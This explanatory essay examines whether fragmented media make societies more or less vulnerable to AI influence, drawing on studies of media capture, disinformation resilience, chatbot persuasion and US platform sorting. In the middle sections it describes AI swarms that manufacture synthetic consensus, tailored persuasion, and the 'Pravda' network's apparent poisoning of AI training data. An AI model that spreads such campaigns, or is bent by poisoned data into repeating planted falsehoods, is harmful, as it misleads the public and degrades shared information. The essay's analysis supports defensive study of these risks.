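# Fragmented media and vulnerability to AI influence

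## What fragmentation and AI influence mean

An information ecosystem is the set of outlets, platforms, chatbots and personal contacts through which a society gets and passes on information. Fragmentation is its division into channels that share few users, sources or controllers. AI influence is a change that an AI system causes in what people believe or do, through what it says, writes, selects or edits, whether or not anyone intended it. Some researchers expect fragmentation to protect a society from AI influence, because no single AI or campaign reaches everybody. Others expect it to make a society more vulnerable, because separate audiences are easier targets and corrections travel slowly between them.

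The best argument for the protective view comes from work on media capture, in which politicians or owners bend news coverage to their own ends. In 2020 the economist Andrea Prat set out a simple model of capture in *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. An incumbent wants to bury a damaging story that any of *n* outlets could print. Because a scoop brings revenue and prestige, the incumbent has to pay every outlet for what it gives up by staying silent, and the total grows with *n*. Prat also reports that in countries where the top five newspapers hold less than 75% of the audience, the most senior elected politician stays in office about five years on average, compared with over ten where they hold more. This is only a correlation, and leaders who stay in office longer also have more time to concentrate the press.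 Applied to AI, the argument is that when a biased chatbot or a hidden campaign operates in one channel, the other channels remain free to contradict it.

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) start from the same division but fear the opposite outcome. They describe swarms, which are sets of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities, pursue a shared goal in varied words, adapt to replies and need little human supervision. Echo chambers, groups whose members mostly meet views they already hold, give a swarm ready-made targets. Its operator can map a community, match its slang and beliefs, and plant the same claim in many communities at once, creating a synthetic consensus, a false appearance that many independent people agree. The operator can also keep groups apart by feeding each one a different false story, and a correction then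 has to reach every group separately.

Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional, and the precedent they cite is weak. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran its Twitter operation in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues respond that the operation was limited by its reliance on human labour, and that AI removes much of that limit. This is convincing about the volume and variety of posts, but it is less clear that more posts would have travelled far beyond the 1%.

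### Four kinds of fragmentation

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "fragmentation", which covers at least four conditions. A society can have any of them without the others.

Audiences can spread over many channels, so that people who use one outlet seldom use others. Fletcher and Nielsen studied this in six countries in *Are News Audiences Increasingly Fragmented?*, using a method developed by the media researchers Webster and Ksiazek. For each pair of outlets, the method finds the share of the population that uses both. It counts the two audiences as overlapping only if that share exceeds the product of the outlets' reaches, which is the overlap expected by chance. If two outlets reach 50% and 20% of the public, for example, more than 10% must use both for their audiences to count as overlapping. Fletcher and Nielsen found more fragmentation in Denmark and the United Kingdom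 than in Spain and the United States.

Audiences can also sort by politics, with the left gathering at some outlets and the right at others. Fletcher, Cornia and Nielsen compared 12 countries, including Britain, in *How polarized are online and offline news audiences?* and found the most politically divided audiences in the United States. So Americans overlap more than the British in the outlets they use but also sort more by politics. Both can be true because a person can watch one strongly partisan channel and still share several general outlets with people who vote the other way. Audiences can also separate for reasons that have little to do with politics. Studies that Fletcher and Nielsen review find that language and geography better explain how audiences cluster among the world's most popular websites.

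Who controls media channels is a separate question from who uses them. In Peru under President Alberto Fujimori, people could choose among several television networks and newspapers. The records of his security chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, link his payments to most of those outlets with neutral or positive coverage of the president. A decentralised platform is a social network whose hosting, moderation or feeds several independent parties can run. It allows the reverse of the Peruvian case, because everyone can read the same posts but nobody can filter them for everyone.

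The personal ties through which people pass on news can also split into clusters. Even in a town where every household watches the same evening bulletin, people may discuss it only in family or church chat groups, and a rumour that starts in one group may never reach a neighbour who knows it is false. Clusters matter most where people copy each other, as in an information cascade, where one person after another follows earlier choices and sets aside what they know themselves.

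The two opening arguments conflict less than they seemed to once we distinguish the four kinds of fragmentation. Prat's argument is about control, while Schroeder and colleagues are mostly worried about political sorting and clusters, so both could be right about the same country.

### Three routes of AI influence

One route to influence is a single, widely used AI that leans one way. The lean may come from the training data or from an owner's instructions, and it can reach anyone who asks a relevant question. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) cites experiments in which politically biased AI, built into people's news reading, shifted their opinions, and treats them as evidence that a model good at predicting beliefs is well placed to change them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) adds that if audiences cannot screen out false claims,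 the accuracy of AI persuasion depends mainly on the people who build and deploy the model. Divided control of AI limits this route, since a lean in one company's chatbot does not by itself affect people who use another's.

A second route is for one operator to run many AI-written accounts. People adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think, and a crowd's judgement is more reliable than an individual's only when its members judge independently. The accounts make one operator's message look like the independent views of many people. Because the operator can use several platforms at once, separate ownership of the platforms does not stop the operation, and may leave each company seeing only part of it.

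This route can also feed into the chatbots. Schroeder and colleagues point to the "Pravda" network, a pro-Kremlin operation that copies articles across hundreds of web domains with few human visitors. They infer that it is aimed at the programs that collect training text for AI models. An operator who succeeds gets the same false story into several companies' models at once, so having a choice of chatbots no longer protects users.

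AI can also tailor messages to individuals. A tailored message is one that a person or system writes or chooses for a particular person or group, using information about them. A chatbot can do a version of this during a conversation by answering the objection a person has just raised. Tailoring doesn't require a shared channel, and people outside the exchange may never learn what the AI told its user, which makes it hard for them to rebut it publicly.

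### An accounting rule

To compare these routes it helps to separate how many people a message gets to from what it does to them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, take this distinction from the political scientist John Zaller: a voter must receive a message before accepting or rejecting it. Extended to a whole society, the idea gives a simple rule:

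average shift = (share of people reached × share of those exposed to the message × effect on an exposed person) − what rival messages and corrections undo

Here, a person is "reached" if they use the channel and "exposed" if they see the message there. The numbers in the table are invented and based on the assumption that nobody uses more than one of the five small channels. Effects are in points on a 100-point opinion scale.

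| Invented case | People reached | Exposed, of those reached | Effect on an exposed person | Undone | Average shift in the society | Average shift among the channel's users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant channel | 60% | 50% | 4 points | one quarter | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| One of five small channels | 12% | 50% | 4 points | one tenth | 0.22 | 1.80 |
| All five small channels, with tailored messages | 60% | 50% | 5 points | one tenth | 1.35 | 2.25 |

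An AI confined to one small channel moves the society about a quarter as much as an AI in the dominant channel. An operator who enters all five small channels moves it more than an AI in the dominant channel does, because in this example tailoring raises the effect and corrections seldom cross between channels. The break-even point lies between three channels (0.81) and four (1.08), so on these assumptions fragmentation protects the society until an operator has entered most of the channels. The rule leaves out copying from person to person, which could raise any of the totals.

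The exposure terms can matter a great deal in practice. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes how Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand studied 13,206 links about the COVID-19 vaccine. They tested 130 headlines on survey participants, used the results to predict how persuasive the rest would be, and multiplied these effects by Facebook's view counts. Headlines that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more harm per view but drew only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views. Unflagged content that cast doubt on the vaccine reduced intentions to get vaccinated an estimated 46 times more than the flagged headlines did. One headline about a doctor's death, from a well-regarded news source, had over six times the views of all the flagged material combined.

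Chen and colleagues found the same constraint with chatbots. In their first experiment, a conversation with a chatbot raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points a month later, roughly as much as a video of a human advocate did. But when they bought advertisements on Meta's platforms offering a dollar for a chat, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw them held a conversation of at least two statements. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would yield about 57,000 votes, or 0.04% of the people shown it.

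Their estimates of the cost per persuaded voter, $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by ordinary video advertising, make the advertising look too expensive. They counted the chatbot's full survey effect but only 1% of the video's, the lowest guess among 12 experts. At the experts' median guess of 14%, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter.

Chen and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer work suggests that the effect on an exposed person has grown. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* also reports that AI's effect lasted at least as well as the human persuaders' did. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares recent models with real campaign advertisements and concludes that AI can be a powerful alternative. Getting people into the conversation is still difficult, but less so if they open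 the chatbot of their own accord.

### What "vulnerable" can mean

The average shift is one measure of vulnerability, but people often have a different one in mind. Someone worried about a stolen election wants to know the worst case, meaning the largest effect a single controller could deliberately have on the whole society. *Media Power* (Prat, 2018) defines a media organisation's power as its ability to induce voters to make choices they would not make if reporting were unbiased, and derives an upper limit for it.

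The limit depends on attention share, which is the fraction of a person's news consumption that goes to one source, averaged over all voters. Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Prat illustrates this with a fictional country of 20 million people and six news sources. Two television channels have 10 million viewers each, so ordinary ratings would show them as equal. The first channel's viewers use no other source, so its attention share is 50%. The second channel's viewers also read and browse elsewhere, so its share is 18.75%.

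Using survey data from 36 countries, Prat and Patrick Kennedy found that each had at least one media organisation with an attention share of 8% or more. Columbia Business School reports that if a quarter of voters are naive enough to follow a source's lead, such an organisation could move 1% of the vote from one side to the other, changing the margin by two percentage points.

Harm to one group can rise while the average harm falls. In the invented table, the AI confined to a small channel moves society as a whole far less than the AI in the dominant channel, but it moves the small channel's users more (1.80 points against 1.50) because corrections seldom reach them. People with nothing to check a claim against are most at risk. Prat and Kennedy found that older people, women, low earners and people without a college education tend to use fewer news sources.

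Fragmentation can also shorten or lengthen the time a falsehood survives. With many independent outlets, somebody is more likely to publish a correction, but it takes longer to reach people when audiences are separate. Sometimes nobody writes a correction at all. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of risks in Africa, cites research from Ethiopia and Mali in which pressure on fact-checkers and poor access to reliable sources could steer their work away from sensitive political claims. More outlets would not help much there unless some were free of that pressure.

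### Where people get news in 2026

How much this matters depends on which news sources people use. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) draws on a survey of 97,520 people in 48 markets, most of them countries. Each week, 54% get news from social media and video networks, 52% from television, 51% from news organisations' own websites and apps, and 10% from AI chatbots, up from 7% a year earlier. This is the first year that social and video networks have led. They are the main source of news for 30% of people overall, 18% in Germany and 48% in Indonesia.

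That 54% is divided among several services, but Meta owns two of them, Facebook and Instagram. Facebook reaches 43% of people for news, YouTube 34%, Instagram 26% and TikTok 20%. The share of people who get news only from social and video networks has doubled since 2020, to 12%. Many of these people see news occasionally while doing something else online, much like the viewers in Prat's example who have a single source.

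Chatbots still supplement other news sources. Only 1% of people call AI their main source of news, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Weekly use for news is lowest in the United Kingdom, at 4%, while in South Korea it doubled within a year to 14%. Use ranges from 5% in the oldest age group to 17% in the youngest. Among people aged 18 to 24, 52% name social media, video networks or chatbots as their main source, while television still leads among those aged 45 and over.

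Most people who ask chatbots about the news are heavy news users with plenty of other sources, so for now a chatbot's attention share is low even among its own users. Among users, 44% trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. The 10% figure counts only standalone services such as ChatGPT and Gemini, not the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, so the share of people who see AI-written answers about the news is probably higher.

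## Countries with shared and divided audiences compared

If fragmentation makes a society more vulnerable, countries where most people follow the same news should cope better with falsehoods than countries with divided audiences. In *Resilience to Online Disinformation*, Humprecht, Esser and Van Aelst (2020) built a framework for testing such ideas. They define disinformation as misleading content produced for profit, for political ends or out of malice. In a resilient country, few people encounter disinformation, and those who do are less inclined to support it or pass it on. The researchers expected fragmentation to weaken resilience by slowing corrections and giving false claims more places to enter.

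Humprecht and colleagues gathered data on seven conditions in 18 Western democracies. They put the conditions on a common scale of standard deviations (SD, the typical spread of values across the countries), with higher scores meaning more resilience. They then used a regression to estimate how each condition relates to reported exposure to disinformation when the other six stay constant. The exposure data came from a 2018 survey that asked people whether they had come across completely made-up stories in the past week. A negative figure in the table means that a higher score on that condition went with less reported disinformation, as they expected.

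| Condition expected to help | Measure | Change in reported exposure per SD |
|---|---|---|
| Little populism | Populist parties' vote share in 2018, its change since 2008, and leaders' speeches | −0.10 |
| Little polarisation | Expert ratings of political disagreement and of how differently online outlets present major news | +0.30 |
| Trust in news | Survey answers about news in general and the news people use themselves | −0.56* |
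| Strong public broadcasting | Public television's audience share and public funding | −0.16 |
| Shared media | Share of people who use the country's most popular news source | +0.32 |
| Little social media news | Survey answers about getting and sharing news on social media | −0.62* |
| Small online market | Number of internet users | −0.41* |

*Statistically significant at the 5% level.

Contrary to expectation, countries with a larger leading outlet reported slightly more disinformation, although the link could easily be chance. Humprecht and colleagues blame the survey question, since people who believe a false story will not report it as false. When they replaced the survey with expert ratings of how much governments and parties spread disinformation, shared media was linked to less disinformation, but the link was still not significant. The seven conditions together explained 40% of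 the variation between countries in these ratings. That is weak support, because seven unrelated variables would explain about 41% of the variation among 18 countries by chance. The conditions explained 83% of the variation in the survey answers, which is well above that level.

The measure is also crude because it records only the reach of one outlet, not whether the audiences of the others overlap. Humprecht and colleagues describe Denmark and the United Kingdom as less fragmented than Spain and the United States. Fletcher and Nielsen, who measured overlap, found the reverse. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a country can have one outlet that nearly everybody uses and dozens of others with little audience in common.

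### Three groups of countries

To sort the countries, Humprecht and colleagues used Ward's method of cluster analysis. Each country starts as a group of its own, described by its seven scores. At every step the method merges the two groups whose union adds least to the differences within groups, and the researchers stop when the next merger would force together countries that are clearly unlike. They stopped at three groups:

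- Austria, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, with high scores on most conditions;
- Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain, with more polarisation and populism, less trust and heavier use of social media for news;
- the United States alone, with a huge advertising market, weak public broadcasting, fragmented audiences, high polarisation and low trust.

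France appears in none of the groups. Humprecht and colleagues call the United States the most vulnerable country, but they clustered countries using only the seven conditions, without information about what people saw or believed. The label therefore depends on the theory that these conditions matter.

The American case also shows why the effect of fragmentation is hard to isolate. The United States has almost every condition that might make a country vulnerable, so any of them could be responsible. Across the whole sample, countries with a larger leading outlet tended to have stronger public broadcasting (a correlation of 0.54, where 1 would be a perfect match) and smaller markets (0.62). The correlations with low polarisation (0.26) and trust (0.31) were weaker and not significant. A regression can separate overlapping conditions if it has enough cases, but 18 countries are very few for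 seven conditions. The direction of cause is also unclear, since separate outlets may polarise people or polarised people may seek them out.

*Disinformation Resilience in Backsliding Democracies* repeats the analysis for 20 European countries, leaving out the United States and Canada and adding Czechia, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia. Without the United States, which was an outlier, the correlations of shared media with public broadcasting (−0.16) and market size (0.07) nearly disappear. That should make the effect of shared media easier to isolate, but it still had no detectable link with reported disinformation, and social media use was the only factor that did.

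The new grouping also separates Belgium and Switzerland from the Nordic countries, mainly because Belgian and Swiss audiences share less media, probably because of language divisions. Both countries have fairly high trust and low polarisation despite their divided audiences. Two cases are too few to establish a general pattern, but they show that fragmentation can occur without the other conditions found in the United States.

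### What people see, believe and share

Studies of individuals avoid the problem of having few countries to compare, although they answer a somewhat different question. In a follow-up published in 2021, Humprecht, Esser and colleagues asked people in Belgium, France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States whether they would pass on false stories. Americans were the most willing. Heavy social media use, use of alternative media and support for populist parties were related to willingness across countries, but most other factors were related to it only in some.

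For *Complicating the Resilience Model*, Boulianne, Tenove and Buffie (2022) surveyed 6,068 people in Canada, France, the United Kingdom and the United States in February 2021. They asked which of five false stories about COVID-19 people had heard, whether or not they knew the stories were false. Americans had heard 1.54 on average, the French 1.61, Canadians 1.37 and the British 1.36. After adjusting for age, politics and news habits, they found no significant difference between the United States and either Canada or the United Kingdom. Some of the stories concerned Paris or an American medical body, which may have raised the French and American figures.

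The countries differed more in how many people said they had ever shared misinformation, even by accident: 22% in the United States, 18% in both France and Canada, and 12% in the United Kingdom. Boulianne and colleagues suggest treating Britain as unusually resilient rather than America as unusually vulnerable. Their figures again depend on people recognising their own mistakes.

Belief in false claims varies far more. For *Justifying an Invasion* (2024), Zilinsky, Theocharis and colleagues asked 19,037 people in 19 countries in April and May 2022 whether they believed two false Kremlin claims: that neo-Nazis controlled Ukraine's government, and that the United States was funding biological weapons research there. A majority of Serbs believed at least one claim, and nearly a quarter of Greeks believed both. In Denmark, Germany, Poland, Sweden and the United Kingdom, over 80% believed neither.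 These results fit the original groups quite well except for Poland, which scores poorly on the framework but has a long history of mistrusting Russia. A country's resilience to one false story may be a poor predictor of its resilience to another.

*News and Misinformation Consumption in Europe* (2023) uses Twitter activity in France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom rather than survey answers. Questionable sources were clearly separate from other news in some countries and mixed in with it in others. Separation could keep falsehoods from spreading or shield them from correction, and a single national score for shared media cannot show which it does.

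### Public broadcasters

Humprecht and colleagues cite comparative studies that found more hard news and better public knowledge of current affairs in countries with strong public broadcasters. Commercial rivals competing for the same viewers also tend to spend more on original content, which can benefit people who don't watch the public broadcaster. In small countries the public broadcaster's news is often the most widely watched programme, so it gives people who otherwise use different outlets some news in common.

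The European retest partly supports this. Countries with stronger public broadcasting reported less disinformation (a correlation of −0.57), while countries with a larger leading outlet did not (0.28, not significant). The link with public broadcasting weakened once the regression held the other conditions constant. However, people in countries with strong public broadcasting also used social media less for news. If a good broadcaster protects people partly by giving them less reason to turn to social media, holding social media use constant hides some of its benefit.

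Boulianne and colleagues found no protective effect among the broadcasters' own users. Each step up a four-point scale of use was associated with higher odds of reporting exposure to COVID-19 misinformation, by 24% for the BBC and 23% for Canada's CBC. Use of the BBC, the CBC or France Télévisions had no detectable link with sharing misinformation. Regular viewers may be better at recognising false stories, perhaps because the broadcasters report on them. Comparing viewers with non-viewers would also miss any benefit that reaches both groups, such as the BBC raising the general standard of British news.

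### When one owner or party controls the news

A channel that most of a country follows is also a tempting target for anyone who wants to control what the public hears. *Beyond online disinformation*, by Dragomir, Rúas-Araújo and Horowitz, points out that traditional outlets in many European countries spread disinformation themselves, often under government direction. In such cases, high trust and a large shared audience would help the disinformation spread.

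Hungary is the best-documented case in the European retest. After Viktor Orbán's party Fidesz returned to power in 2010, political pressure drove out foreign investors, and businessmen close to the government bought up media outlets. *Disinformation Resilience in Backsliding Democracies* measures media capture with expert ratings of censorship, self-censorship, bias against the opposition, criticism of the government in major outlets and the range of views online. On this index, where a lower score means more capture, Hungary scores 0.10, Poland 0.32, Czechia 0.64 and Slovakia 0.80. Across the 20 countries, more capture was associated with more reported disinformation (an absolute correlation of 0.72).

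Yet Hungary's most popular news source, used by about 60% of Hungarians, was RTL Klub, a foreign-owned broadcaster that stressed its independence. In Poland, where the Law and Justice party had turned the state broadcaster into a mouthpiece, the most popular source was TVN, which was also foreign-owned and was critical of the government. In both countries, a large shared audience helped opposition to the government's version of events survive. The danger came from one party controlling many outlets at once, much as Montesinos did in Peru, and having many channels to choose from gave little protection against it.

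Trust in the media is also harder to interpret where the media are captured. Poles trusted the media more than people in the other three countries did, although Poland's press-freedom ranking had fallen to its lowest ever. According to the retest, high trust combined with capture is likely to lead to disaster. Its regression supports this less clearly. Taken at face value, the coefficients imply that more trust goes with less reported disinformation, even where media are captured. But the same pattern would appear if people who trusted a captured outlet failed to notice its falsehoods, so the survey question about disinformation is least useful where capture is worst.

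Zilinsky and colleagues asked about belief directly, which avoids that difficulty. In most countries, people who watched more television news believed the Kremlin's claims less. With politics, demographics and conspiratorial thinking held constant, the heaviest viewers scored about 0.24 points lower on a five-point scale than people who never watched. In Serbia and Romania, heavier viewers believed the claims more. Government influence over television could explain this, but Zilinsky and colleagues did not record which channels people watched or what those channels broadcast. Hungary followed the general pattern, possibly because so many Hungarians watched RTL Klub.

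### AI-generated falsehoods

Nearly all of this evidence predates widespread use of chatbots. Even *Generational Differences in Digital Resilience in Four Countries* (Boulianne, 2026) relies on a survey from February 2021. The framework does not measure how many people ask AI about the news or how many ask the same model.

Two newer experiments do include AI-made material. In *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, Stefkovics and Gere (2026) showed eight headlines about the war in Ukraine to 27,000 people in 27 European countries. Four were true and four were false, and AI had written two of each. On a four-point scale of how real they seemed, true headlines averaged 2.60 and false ones 2.15. AI-written headlines averaged 2.40 and human-written ones 2.34, and this gap was small in every country.

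Stefkovics and Gere found that people's ability to tell true from false differed between countries but followed no clear regional pattern. Shared media would help mainly by limiting how many people see a falsehood and by bringing them a rebuttal. The experiment tested neither effect, because it showed everyone the same headlines and gave nobody a correction. Its results therefore may not count against a framework that separates northern from southern Europe.

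In *False failures, real distrust* (2025), Ahmed, Masood and colleagues compared the United States, where media are fragmented and polarised, with Singapore, where media are centralised and close to the state. In June 2023 they showed some participants an AI-generated image of a collapsed local bridge and the rest nothing. Among 303 Americans, average distrust of the government on a five-point scale was 3.48 for those who saw the image and 3.19 for the others, a difference of 0.24 SD. Among 310 Singaporeans, the averages were 2.46 and 2.51, which was not a significant difference.

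Ahmed and colleagues read this as a sign that the image is more destabilising in America, but they tested each country separately. In a rough calculation from their published averages, the difference between the two effects falls just short of statistical significance (p of about 0.08). Even if the difference is real, Singapore's result would not show that centralised media protect people from falsehoods in general. The image made the government look incompetent, which contradicts what state-aligned media usually report. A false story in the government's favour might be much more effective there.

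The country comparisons are most relevant to AI-written posts and articles that circulate in public, where a trusted broadcaster can notice a false claim and answer it. They are much less relevant to chatbots, whose answers are private. If most of a country consulted the same chatbot, it would also become a shared channel that somebody could capture. To study that risk, researchers would need to know what share of each country's news passes through each company's models and who can change the answers, but none of these studies measured either.

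## Six social platforms in two US elections

The country comparisons treated social media as a single source of news, but in the United States the people who post about politics on one platform can differ sharply from those on another. Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem*, compared Bluesky, Facebook, Reddit, Truth Social, Twitter (now X) and YouTube during the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. They concluded that the platforms fit a pattern of platform sorting, in which users move toward platforms where most people share their politics. They call a platform with a clear political majority an echo platform.

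When two groups hostile to each other use different platforms, they no longer meet by accident, as they might on Facebook, and no single company can put a warning on a false story for both groups.

The same team had already found echo platforms in 2020. *Ideological Fragmentation of the Social Media Ecosystem* (2024) covers 117 million election posts on nine platforms, including small alternatives such as Gab and Parler. These carried more unreliable news than the big platforms, and their users agreed with each other more. The newer study adds Bluesky, a decentralised platform whose users lean left, and examines whether the differences between platforms last from one election to the next.

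### Measuring a platform's politics

Di Martino and colleagues based their measurements on links, because a Reddit thread and a YouTube video share little else that researchers could compare. They collected posts about the elections, mostly by searching for candidates' names, and kept the links to websites rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. This organisation places news outlets on a scale from extreme left to extreme right and marks some as questionable, for reasons such as extreme bias, conspiracy theories or poor sourcing.

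| Platform | Rated links, 2020 | Rated links, 2024 | Share from questionable sources, 2020 | Share from questionable sources, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 5.17 million | 663,000 | 23.9% | 16.7% |
| Reddit | 372,000 | 113,000 | 4.4% | 3.6% |
| Twitter/X | 69.58 million | 1.45 million | 18.3% | 30.4% |
| YouTube | 117,000 | 583,000 | 34.8% | 25.3% |
| Bluesky | – | 305,000 | – | 2.9% |
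| Truth Social | – | 172,000 | – | 79.8% |

The totals for 2020 and 2024 are not comparable because the researchers had to change their methods. For Twitter, they had 126 million posts from the platform's search service in 2020, but about 22 million from another team's collection in 2024. Meta closed the tool they had used for Facebook. On YouTube, they recovered 7,002 of the original 12,991 channels and added the channels of 1,480 news outlets. The Reddit data come from a single forum, r/politics. The researchers therefore compared proportions, which barely changed when they restricted every platform to the same dates. That check does not rule out differences in how posts were selected for each collection.

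On Twitter/X, left-wing sources fell from 16% of all rated links to 10%, and left-centre sources fell from 48% to 34%. Together they lost 20 percentage points, of which right-leaning sources gained about 11 and centre sources roughly nine. Reddit stayed on the left, and Facebook moved somewhat toward the centre. Bluesky's links went mostly to left and left-centre outlets, and Truth Social's mostly to right and extreme-right ones.

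On Truth Social, 51% of all engagement with rated links went to Rumble, a video-hosting site, so the 85% counted as questionable must include Rumble. Because Rumble hosts many people's videos, a single label for the whole site is weak evidence about any particular video.

What people post and what their audience responds to can differ, so Di Martino and colleagues also calculated an engagement-to-share ratio for each political leaning on each platform:

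engagement-to-share ratio = share of all engagement that a leaning's sources receive ÷ share of all links that go to those sources

Engagement here means likes, comments, reposts and similar actions. If left-wing sources supplied 20% of the links and received 30% of the engagement, their ratio would be 1.5. A high ratio can reflect one very popular outlet rather than a broad preference for its politics. Fox News alone received about half of YouTube's engagement in 2020.

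To allow for this, the researchers kept each outlet's links and engagement unchanged, randomly shuffled the political labels among the outlets and recalculated the ratio. They did this 1,000 times for each platform. If the real ratio is more extreme than nearly all the shuffled ones, it is unlikely to be due to chance in which outlets carried the label.

Reddit users engaged more than expected with left-leaning sources, and Facebook users did so with right-leaning ones. YouTube users favoured the right in 2020 and the left in 2024. Centrist sources generally received less engagement than expected, except on Truth Social. On Bluesky, right-leaning sources made up about 7% of the links and received a significantly smaller share of the engagement. X fits the theory less well. The links shared there shifted to the right, but in 2024 the only sources with significantly more engagement than expected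 were on the left.

### From Twitter to Bluesky

Di Martino and colleagues then compared which websites drew engagement on each platform. They listed the 20 most engaging sites on each, 79 different sites in all, and scored every pair of platforms for similarity. A score of 1 means that engagement was spread over the sites in the same proportions, and 0 means that the platforms shared none of the sites. Between 2020 and 2024, the similarity was 0.80 for YouTube, 0.72 for Reddit, 0.66 for Facebook and only 0.48 for Twitter/X. The closest match to Twitter in 2020 was Bluesky in 2024, at 0.61.

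Two newspapers account for much of that match. *The New York Times* drew 10.4% of the engagement on Twitter in 2020, 1.8% on X in 2024 and 11.4% on Bluesky. *The Washington Post* drew 7.3%, 1.2% and 9.0%. The researchers describe engagement on the old Twitter and on Bluesky as nearly identical, which is too strong for a score of 0.61.

They also gave each active user a leaning score, the average rating of the sites that person linked to, from −1 (extreme left) to +1 (extreme right). The method is crude. Someone who shares two left-centre links (−0.33 each) and one right-wing link (+0.66) scores zero, the same as someone who shares only centrist news, and a person who links to an article to mock it counts as a supporter. Still, the platforms differed greatly. Bluesky's users were strongly left-leaning and Truth Social's were mostly on the extreme right. X had lost left-leaning users since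 2020 and gained right-leaning ones, which made the two groups closer in size. The combined distribution of X and Bluesky users in 2024 looked like that of Twitter in 2020, although the researchers judged this by eye.

The researchers found no sign that this happened because large numbers of people on X changed their minds. They followed 6,786 users who had posted at least ten times in both elections. Of those who leaned left in 2020, 96.2% still did in 2024, as did 87.4% of those who leaned right. The researchers compared these figures with a simulation in which each person's score drifted at random, by as much as that person's links usually varied. In the simulation, 90.9% of left-leaning users and 88.1% of right-leaning users stayed on the same side. Left-leaning users were thus steadier than random drift would predict, and right-leaning users were about as steady.

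Di Martino and colleagues interpret these results as sorting, meaning that the old Twitter audience split up without changing its views. They could not observe people moving between platforms, because they did not match any X account to a Bluesky account and the 6,786 people they tracked are by definition those who stayed. Their data also cannot separate the possible causes, such as Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022, changes in moderation or the users' own tastes. They therefore say that the data do not support strong causal claims about why people sort.

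Survey evidence suggests that some of the missing left-leaning users are still on X but have stopped posting. Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, used the American National Election Studies, which survey nationally representative samples of citizens. When he weighted users by how often they posted about politics, Twitter had a Democratic lead of about 45 percentage points in 2020 and a modest Republican lead in 2024. Among all users, however, Democratic voters still slightly outnumbered Republican ones.

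Törnberg's figures partly support the sorting account. Users of the smaller platforms, which his survey grouped together, moved about 20 points toward the Democrats. But the group did not grow, and the political differences between the audiences of the large platforms narrowed. A study of shared links would not show this, because it covers only people who post.

In later surveys, X's users leaned further right. Baltimore Fishbowl's *Some social media platforms become more polarized reflecting a hyper partisan America* reports that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to use X in Pew Research Center's 2023 survey, but that most of its users were Republican by 2025.

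Bluesky's left lean is better established. Nogara, Samieyan Sahneh and colleagues (2025), in *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky*, recorded activity on the platform for 56 days around its opening to the public in February 2024. They also found mostly left-leaning users, who tended to share credible sources, so the lean existed months before the election. However, they relied on the same political ratings as Di Martino and colleagues, and only about 1% of the posts contained a rated link. Even a platform whose users mostly lean one way can hold separate audiences, as 44% of Bluesky posts after the opening were in Japanese.

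### The dispute over echo chambers

Whether sorting matters depends partly on whether echo chambers exist, which is an older dispute. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (2024) examined 129 studies and traced much of the disagreement to differences in method. Studies that map who interacts with whom on a platform often find echo chambers, while studies of what people see across all their media tend not to. Both findings can be right, because people sorted into separate groups on one channel often share others.

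Facebook data from 2020 support the sceptics. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) used data on every active adult Facebook user in the United States. The typical user got 50.4% of what they saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics and 14.7% from those on the other side. News made up only 6.7% of the typical feed and politics 6.9%. Only 20.6% of users got more than three-quarters of what they saw from like-minded sources, but Facebook had 231 million monthly users, so that is about 48 million people.

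Most Americans also use more than one platform, 2.6 on average in Törnberg's 2024 data. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (2025), 84% of adults use YouTube and 71% use Facebook, so at least 55% use both. The most sorted platforms are the smallest, with 4% of adults using Bluesky and 3% using Truth Social, compared with 21% using X.

Platform sorting answers one of the sceptics' points, because a study that looks for separate camps within a single platform may find none if all its users belong to the same camp, and would then miss their separation from people on other platforms. Gab may be an example. *Echo Chambers on Social Media* (2020), a comparison of four platforms, found clear echo chambers on Facebook and Twitter but not on Reddit or Gab. The later study of nine platforms found that Gab was one of several alternative platforms with unusually uniform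 users.

Di Martino and colleagues don't answer the stronger objection, that people have other sources, because they measured what people posted on each platform, not what each person saw across all of them. A Bluesky user who also watches Fox News on YouTube appears in their data, if at all, as two unrelated accounts.

### Do like-minded surroundings change minds?

In 2020, Nyhan and colleagues worked with Meta to test whether weakening echo chambers changes people's opinions. For three months around the election, Facebook moved posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in the feeds of a random half of the participants. The final sample was 23,377 people. Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what the treated users saw, compared with 53.7% for the others. The share from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, because politically mixed sources replaced more of the like-minded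 content.

The researchers chose in advance to measure eight attitudes, including belief in false claims, extremity of views and affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other). None changed detectably, and the study was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction.

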